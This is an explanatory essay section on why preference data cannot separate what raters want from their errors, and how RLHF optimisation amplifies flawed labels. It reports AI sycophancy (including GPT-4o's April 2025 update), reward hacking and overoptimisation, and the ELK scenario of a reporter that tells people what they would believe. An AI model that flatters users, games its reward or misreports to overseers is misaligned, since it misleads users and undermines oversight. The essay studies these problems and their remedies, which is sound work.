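Collecting labels on many different pairs doesn't solve the problem. In the Boltzmann choice model, only the product $\beta r$ affects what a rater chooses, and $\beta r = (-\beta)(-r)$. A rater with ordinary preferences and a $\beta$ of 1 therefore has the same probability of choosing each answer in every pair as a rater with the opposite preferences and a $\beta$ of −1, who tends to pick the answer she likes less. Nobody believes that raters are like this in general, so developers rule out negative values of $\beta$ without discussion. It is much more plausible that most raters choose wrongly on one kind of question, such as questions where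 a false answer sounds more confident than a true one.

### Three useless explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain a person's behaviour by a pair: a goal $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a goal into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues the goal, including skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person's actual behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

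Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, any goal can fit that behaviour. This is because one possible planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions, produces the person's actual behaviour whatever goal it is given. If a café owner prefers praise to a warning about the rent, that choice fits a goal of going bankrupt as well as a goal of running a thriving business.

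Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three "degenerate" pairs that fit all behaviour.

| Goal | Planner | Why the café owner picks the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None, so every action scores 0 | Produces her actual behaviour, whatever the goal | The planner produces that choice automatically |
| To do exactly what she does, so her actual action scores 1 and all others 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Picking it scores 1 |
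| The reverse, so her actual action scores −1 and all others 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Picking it scores −1 |

These pairs all predict her behaviour perfectly, but none of them is useful to anyone who wants to help her. An AI system that accepted the first would have no goal to pursue. If it accepted the second, it would help her do what she was already going to do, including her mistakes. If it accepted the third, it would try to stop her from doing any of it.

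The potential harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI system does, its actions would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some goal consistent with the person's behaviour. They measure how bad actions are by how far the result falls short of the best achievable for that goal.

### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Scientists also face endless explanations for any set of observations, and they usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule, Occam's razor, does not eliminate the explanation that a café owner pursues the opposite of her goals.

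They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair that fits the person's behaviour, including the true one. Running its planner on its goal produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. Another short addition turns the behaviour into one of the three degenerate pairs, for example by adding "do this whatever the goal". So, for some small number $c$,

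$$\text{length of a degenerate pair} \le \text{length of any pair that fits} + c.$$

The true pair can therefore never be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The size of $c$ depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the true pair very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that $c$ is small in any reasonable language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't let Occam's razor identify the true pair either.

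Favouring simpler explanations also can't establish whether a person wants something or its exact opposite. If a goal and a planner together fit the person's judgements, reversing the sign of both gives another pair that fits and is about as simple, because in most programming languages finding the lowest score takes no more code than finding the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is weaker. They point out that a sensible account of a person must include how biased she is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what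 counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases. This all suggests that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the true pair could still be the shortest way to describe it. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to tell whether a goal or its reverse is the true one.

### What has to come from outside the data

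To separate preference from error, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this limit to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case.

RLHF already relies on such an assumption, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats the answer that raters choose more often as the better one. The methods in the previous section replace this with other assumptions. Horter and colleagues, for example, gave less weight to labels that an AI judge flagged as biased, so their method assumes the judge's standard for what counts as bias. They acknowledge that it is hard to say what it means to recover a person's true preference when she expressed a different one.

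Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's third pair, the person's statements would be as perverse as her other actions. We trust statements because we assume people usually try to say what they mean.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the workings of a person's mind could provide evidence that her actions don't. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, holding a hand that beats almost anything he could have. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice decides to match his bet rather than fold, which fits two opposite goals:

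- She wants to win money, and the odds tell her that Bob's hand is probably weaker.
- She wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence tells her that his hand is stronger.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, but only if we knew what the parts of the program stood for. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way. We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. That would normally settle the matter, but only because we'd assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

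### Christiano's lookup table

Before the 2017 experiments with video clips, their lead author, Paul Christiano, made the argument informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines that researchers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because real researchers have far less to work with, but says it is still wide open.

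Developers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person's decisions would also reproduce her mistakes. To do better than she does, an AI system has to copy some parts of her behaviour and discard others, and improving predictive accuracy doesn't identify which. The model of human error therefore determines what the system will do differently from the person, and Christiano calls it "the main affair".

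The problem is therefore less serious for developers who only want to match human judgement. It is also less serious in narrow domains where people act almost rationally and a simple account of error is roughly correct. Christiano thinks that inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He isn't sure that better psychology would help, since it might only show that the question has no well-defined answer (see the second section).

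### Predicting the judgement instead of the truth

A related problem arises even when the question has a definite answer and every label is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera, but the diamond could be swapped for a fake or the camera could be tampered with. The system predicts what the camera will show, so its internal calculations must reflect any tampering. The developers want to train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using those calculations.

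They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on them:

- A direct translator finds where the system's calculations represent the diamond and reports what has happened to it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

A model that answers honestly and a model that says what people would believe give different answers only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. The training data contains no such cases, because people couldn't label them reliably.

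Predictable mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The formula in the first section adds $-\ln P$ for each label, so a translator that is 98% confident in every answer receives a total penalty of about 98. A simulator that predicts each mistake receives a penalty close to zero. Christiano, Cotra and Xu write that any mistake would favour the simulator, but this requires the mistakes to be predictable. If the 20 wrong labels were random slips, the simulator couldn't predict them and would do no better than the translator. Systematic errors, such as trusting whatever looks convincing on camera, would give it an advantage.

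The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a plausible case in which a training method fails, and reject the method if they find one. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. In the experiments described in the previous section, strong models often surpassed the weaker models they learned from, which suggests that training sometimes favours the truth. But they surpassed them by much less when predicting human preferences.

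### A biased user who looks unbiased

All these arguments concern an observer who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an AI system could detect a user's bias by watching and, if not, by intervening. In the model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. She gradually learns to favour the options that seem to work. The system sees her choices but not whether they succeeded.

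Suppose a user chooses among four recipes that turn out well 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. She has a fixed bias, recognising only 75% of successes and mistaking 15% of failures for successes, so the recipes seem to her to work 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose recipes really worked at those rates would have the same experiences and make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish the two users by their choices, however many choices there are. In six simulated settings, a standard machine-learning classifier did no better than chance, identifying the biased user between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time.

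This bias is fairly harmless, because the best recipe still seems best. But in one of the six settings, the user recognised 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes. To her, a recipe that works 90% of the time would seem to work 35% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time would seem to work 70% of the time. She would come to favour the worse recipe, and her choices would look exactly like those of someone for whom it really was better. Both users want a good dinner, but the system can't determine whether its user misjudges the recipes or lives where they work differently.

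In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes. This can trap her with a bad option permanently. In one simulation with four options, the biased user lost 17 times as much over 1,000 rounds as an unbiased user, with losses measured against always choosing the best option.

It also lets the system detect the bias by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing what the user does. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user became easy to distinguish after 16 rounds if the system could force the user to keep trying the option, and after 27 if it could only make the option fail when she chose it. The second approach caused an unbiased user an average of 9.6 failures, compared with 16.1 for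 the first.

These figures come from an extreme case. With the settings Biechy and colleagues used, the biased user would initially notice only about one failure in 3,600. The test took longer to detect weaker biases, and some remained undetected after 600 rounds.

Biechy and colleagues don't know whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, since their proof that watching fails covers only fixed biases. They also don't know which interventions would reveal a fixed bias in a user who sometimes mistakes failures for successes. If a user instead overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, making options fail doesn't reveal her bias, because an unbiased user would see the same failures.

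They tested only simulated users, and they acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They also say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and they recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with evidence users can verify. In a test like this for preference data, researchers might show a rater several proven errors by a model she trusts and check whether her ratings of it change. If her ratings stay the same, she may still have a good reason, such as valuing the model for something other than accuracy.

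### Assumptions people already share

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. When someone runs after a departing bus, nobody thinks he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. An AI system might learn these assumptions from human writing, or developers might build them in.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that language models have already learned some of the assumptions people use to infer preferences from choices. The researchers used an earlier psychology experiment in which people saw someone choose one set of objects over others and inferred what that person liked. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step about 47 such cases, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

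However, people and the model can agree about what someone wants and both be wrong. Both inferred what the person wanted as if the person had chosen rationally, which people don't always do. Liu and colleagues also had language models predict people's choices between gambles, using data on nearly 10,000 problems. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with picking the gamble that pays more on average, but GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94. The comparison overstates people's irrationality, because someone can sensibly accept a lower average payout for less risk. But an observer who overestimates people's rationality will tend to mistake their errors for preferences, which is what critics of preference data worry about.

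Predicting people's behaviour can't separate their preferences from their errors either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat people as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict what they will do. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* replies that we have a different purpose when we work out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it. A wrong prediction about behaviour is easy to notice, but two incompatible accounts of someone's goals can predict the same behaviour.

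### Learning biases where the goal is known

If a developer knows people's goals in some situations, they can compare those goals with what people do, learn their biases, and correct for them elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who had to find rewards on a grid. Of the 12 kinds of simulated people, some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to temptation, and half also made random errors. An algorithm learned how each kind planned from 7,000 examples with known goals, then inferred the goals behind another 1,000 examples.

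Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward someone would get by acting on the inferred goals.

| What the algorithm assumed or learned | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed random error only | 80% |
| Learned biases from known goals | 90% |
| Learned biases and goals together, starting from near-rationality | 85–86% |
| Learned biases and goals together, with no starting assumption | −4 to 3% |

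The results support the idea of learning biases from known goals. The last two rows also show how much an assumption can help. Both algorithms had to learn biases and goals together, but the one that started by assuming that people are nearly rational usually found goals worth pursuing, while the other learned almost nothing useful about people's goals.

Yet one version of the algorithm with no starting assumption predicted behaviour better than the same method starting from near-rationality. For simulated people who made no random errors, it correctly predicted 63 to 73% of their moves on new grids, depending on the bias, compared with 56 to 64%. Its share of the reward was 2.6% for all 12 kinds of people, which suggests that the goals it inferred were unrelated to the people it observed. It seems to have explained their behaviour almost entirely through the planner, much like Armstrong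 and Mindermann's first degenerate pair. So an ordinary learning algorithm can run into this problem even on a simple task.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their positive result. The neural network that learned people's biases planned rather poorly. When simulated people made no random errors, an algorithm that used an exact planner and assumed people were rational earned 88 to 99% of the reward, usually more than the learned models earned. A mildly wrong assumption about how people choose can therefore lose less reward than an attempt to correct it. However, with some simulated people who made random errors, the same algorithm earned as little as 9%.

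The approach also assumes that people have the same biases whether or not the goal is known. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different mental shortcuts for different tasks. A rater's mistakes in checking arithmetic may be of little help in predicting how flattery affects her view of a business plan. Someone also has to decide when the goal is known. Even when researchers assign a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did in the study described in the previous section, they have to assume that participants pursue it.

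A weaker assumption is that people start out ignorant and improve with experience, like someone who watches many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an observer assumes only that her choices eventually become about as good as the best option, he can identify that option by following her latest choice. But he can't always recover how much she values the others. If he also assumes that her random errors follow the Boltzmann rule and that her estimates become accurate, he can recover those values too.

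Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more, but all of these results depend on people learning from experience. Raters usually don't find out how an answer turned out. Even the participants who used a flattering assistant for three weeks, described in the fourth section, had no way to notice its effect on their satisfaction with other people.

### Facts from outside the labels

Information about the world can separate explanations that fit the same labels. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who also saw whether each choice had succeeded could tell the biased user from the unbiased one. This also works for the two worlds at the start of this section if A and B are answers to a factual question and people want the correct one. The developer can give raters 200 similar questions with known answers. Raters should get about 120 right if people judge correctly 60% of the time,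 and about 80 right if people judge wrongly 60% of the time. Chance would usually change these totals by only about 7.

This is probably the most useful reply in practice. It assumes only that raters want correct answers and that they make similar mistakes on questions with known answers and questions nobody can check. The first assumption is reasonable for a question about the dose of a medicine. The second is riskier, because questions with known answers tend to be easier, and the errors that matter most may occur only on hard ones. The reply also helps little where no fact would settle the matter. For example, the rent calculation can show that the café owner's plan will fail, but not how much kindness she should want from the person who tells her.

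### How far the worst case applies

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every logically possible goal, including many that no sane person would attribute to anyone. It guarantees that large harm is possible but doesn't establish how probable that harm is. Two modest assumptions, that raters have goals beyond doing whatever they happen to do and that they choose what they want more often than not, are enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs and the rater who tends to pick whatever she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They surely are sufficient for the first section's example of two explanations of why the sky is blue.

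But such modest assumptions don't settle the cases that worry critics of RLHF. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 pairs, the accurate answer is also the more confident one, and raters choose it 810 times. In the other 100, the inaccurate answer is more confident, and raters choose it 60 times. If raters want accuracy, 850 of their labels are right and confidence misled them in 60 cases. If they care more about a confident tone, 870 are right and those 60 labels express a real preference. Raters are right most of the time on either account.

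Assuming that raters make as few mistakes as possible would favour the second explanation, which involves 130 mistakes instead of 150. A developer who knows that people consult doctors and encyclopaedias for accurate answers has good reason to favour the first, but that knowledge doesn't come from the 1,000 labels. Another million labels of the same kind would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help the developer choose between the two explanations.

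## What happens when a model is optimised against flawed judgements

The harm from wrong labels depends on how strongly a developer optimises a model against them. A reward model trained on flawed labels scores most answers sensibly but overrates some. Training then reinforces high-scoring answers, whether they are good or overrated. Mild optimisation mostly improves the model's answers, but stronger optimisation also produces more answers that score well and that people would not want, so a more effective optimiser can produce a worse model from the same labels.

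### From a 62% majority to a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this process for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that it probably can. Some possible answers agree with the user, and others correct the mistake.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, a lean like the one that some groups of raters showed in the fourth section. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of $\ln(62/38)$, or about 0.5. As the first section explained, training then weights an answer with score $r$ by $e^{k r}$. If 40% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the new odds of agreement are

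$$\frac{40}{60} \times e^{0.5k}.$$

| Optimisation strength $k$ | Answers that agree, if 62% of raters' choices favour agreement | Answers that agree, if 62% favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | under 1% |

Within each column, every row uses the same labels. At $k = 4$, the model agrees with the user's error far more often than raters chose agreement.

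Real answers of each type vary in score, so Shapira and colleagues replace the single gap with averages. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ the same average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$, so agreement increases exactly when this ratio is above 1. For very small $k$, that happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two average scores equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer from a mixed pair. A developer could therefore predict from the labels alone whether mild training will increase or decrease agreement.

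Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections. If 90% of them beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but its average score is 0.09 lower. Extremely mild training would therefore make the model agree slightly less. At $k = 1$, though, the share of agreeing answers rises from 40% to 47%, and at $k = 4$ it reaches 75%, because training has eliminated the grovelling answers and favours the agreeable ones that raters like. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which agreement scores higher on average but a few outstanding corrections win once training is strong enough. A test of lightly trained models may therefore not even predict whether stronger training will make a model agree more or less.

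Training can only reweight answers that the starting model already gives. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident about the facts will hardly change, whatever the user believes, but this holds only for moderate training. In the running example, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at $k = 4$ and 60% at $k = 10$.

### What public reward models favour

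The theory assumes unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took questions about trivia and common misconceptions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

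Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was about the same for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

Shapira and colleagues next used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. They drew the answers from a different language model. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher in the earlier test, and less common on the others.

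This is good evidence that a reward model's bias predicts the effect of optimisation. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because nobody measured how human raters would judge these pairs. The instructions may also have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user may be warmer and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models could have favoured that style. They did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contain no error to correct, such as a question about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

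They also found that one 8-billion-parameter model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. That fits the theory, but a single comparison can't show how common the effect is.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

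$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}.$$

In the running example, the penalty is 0.5 points, which cancels the raters' lean and keeps agreement at 40% however strong the optimisation. They proved that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what else the raters taught, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had before training.

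A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so one proposal is to use the same penalty for all prompts in which the user holds a false belief. The developer still needs to know when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Penalising agreement with users who are right would teach the model to contradict them. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, detected agreement from a model's internal activations. Subtracting that signal from the reward made best-of-$N$ answers less sycophantic.

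Training can also exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the user's view by leaving out the facts against it. With a penalty of 0.5 points, the missed answers escape the penalty and keep their full advantage. Agreement rises from 40% to 42% at $k = 1$, 52% at $k = 4$ and 91% at $k = 10$, when nearly all of it is of the kind that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test the penalty in training.

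### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

The missed answers illustrate Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each of them.

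The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $D$ be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and let $d = \sqrt{D}$. The gain in gold score followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}N, \qquad d\,(a - b \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

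where $a$ reflects the early gain and $b$ how strongly the later decline pulls against it. Under the best-of-$N$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better, so optimisation still delivers half the improvement it seems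 to.

Larger reward models and more labels both led to higher gold scores. Penalising drift from the starting model, as InstructGPT did, worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter version gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically do more damage. However, Gao and colleagues caution that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

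Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The amount of data limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule under which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

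$$\sqrt{\min\{D,\ \ln M\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $D$ passes $\ln M$, pushing further adds little and risks exploiting the reward model. Since $\ln M$ grows slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 40%, if all of them bear on the request at hand. The predicted dependence on $M$ closely matched experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It also held, a little less closely, when random noise had changed about a third of the labels.

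### What the gold score leaves out

Optimising against a reward model can do harm because the model mispredicts the labels or because the labels misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues measured only the harm from misprediction, because they treated their gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model had favoured flattery, their graphs would have shown flattery as an improvement. They name this as the main limitation of their work and cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model could have predicted the raters' labels perfectly and still rewarded the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

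Most later studies have the same limitation. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and left human preferences to future work. The DPO study relied on GPT-4's judgements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a remedy by measuring how often a gold reward model scores the trained model's answers higher. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists other remedies, including combining several reward models and collecting fresh labels during training. These remedies address only errors in predicting labels.

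Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer to measuring human judgement by using datasets in which several raters had scored the same summaries, translations or stories. In most of their tests, they optimised for one rater's scores and treated the other raters' average as the truth. They predicted the gain from mild optimisation as $a\sqrt{D} + bD$, the same form as the best-of-$N$ curve above, and estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items. On the remaining items, this formula predicted the gain more accurately than $a$ alone, which reflects only how well the two sets of scores agree.

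Their forecasts cover values of $D$ only up to 0.10, which is very mild optimisation. Picking the better of two answers gives a $D$ of $\ln 2 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.19. Human ratings also still define the truth, so an error that all the raters make would count as quality.

Measuring accuracy on questions with known answers avoids that problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The closest evidence from human judges is Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more of a model's answers after RLHF, even though its accuracy hardly improved.

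### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

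OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

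OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on training that rewarded the model for being liked. If users overrate agreeable answers, the trial and the training will both contain that error. Standard sycophancy tests might not have detected the change either. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that scores on two such tests hardly changed after training on user feedback.

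User ratings plausibly contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't established that they did. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reported no version of the update trained without the new user-feedback signal, and it withdrew all the changes together, so the rollback can't show which were responsible. According to the first account, OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models, so their use alone can't explain why this update was so much worse than earlier ones.

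Shapira and colleagues suggest why ratings from users might be especially risky. People may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and someone who rates a reply to their own message is likely to believe any mistake that message contains. They therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but they haven't tested this.

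Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a hint that personal involvement may affect how much people favour agreeable replies. Among real users of Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply's margin rose from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were only playing the role of users, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

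### When the same pressure helps

Optimisation amplifies good judgements as readily as bad ones. In the running example, if raters choose the correction 62% of the time, training at $k = 4$ reduces how often the model agrees with the error from 40% to 8%. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, so RLHF's defenders can fairly say it should often make models more truthful.

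However, a model can improve overall while getting much worse on some prompts. Suppose scores are 0.5 points higher for agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 points higher for correction on the other 65%. At $k = 4$, the share of all prompts on which the model agrees with the user's error falls from 40% to 34%, but on the prompts where agreement scores higher, it rises to 83%. A developer who tracks only the average would see progress, and users could not easily tell which of their mistakes the model will endorse.

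Raters can also teach a model to agree too much even if they never reward it for agreeing with an error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will often correctly choose responses that agree with them, and the model may learn a general link between agreement and reward. The same thing happens in Gao and colleagues' example of length, where the model extends a sensible pattern in the training data to cases it doesn't fit.

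The evidence from finished models is mixed. Starling, a model tuned with a public reward model, was only marginally more sycophantic in its feedback on 100 poems than the model it came from. Papadatos and Freedman note that this conflicts with Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that preference training encourages sycophantic feedback.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training, including just before and after preference training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, how often it echoed the user's opinion, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

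| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Echoed the user's opinion | Protected the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It decreased sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was close to zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which doesn't rely on preferences, caused the largest increase after the imitation stage, raising OLMo's rate of echoing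 opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

These results are strong evidence that preference training didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. They are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts that sycophancy can rise or fall depending on what the scores favour. Percentage points also understate some of the changes, because a model that already agrees 85% of the time has little room to agree more. Tülu's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% doubled its odds of echoing the user, a larger increase than the raters' 62% majority produces at $k = 1$ in the running example.

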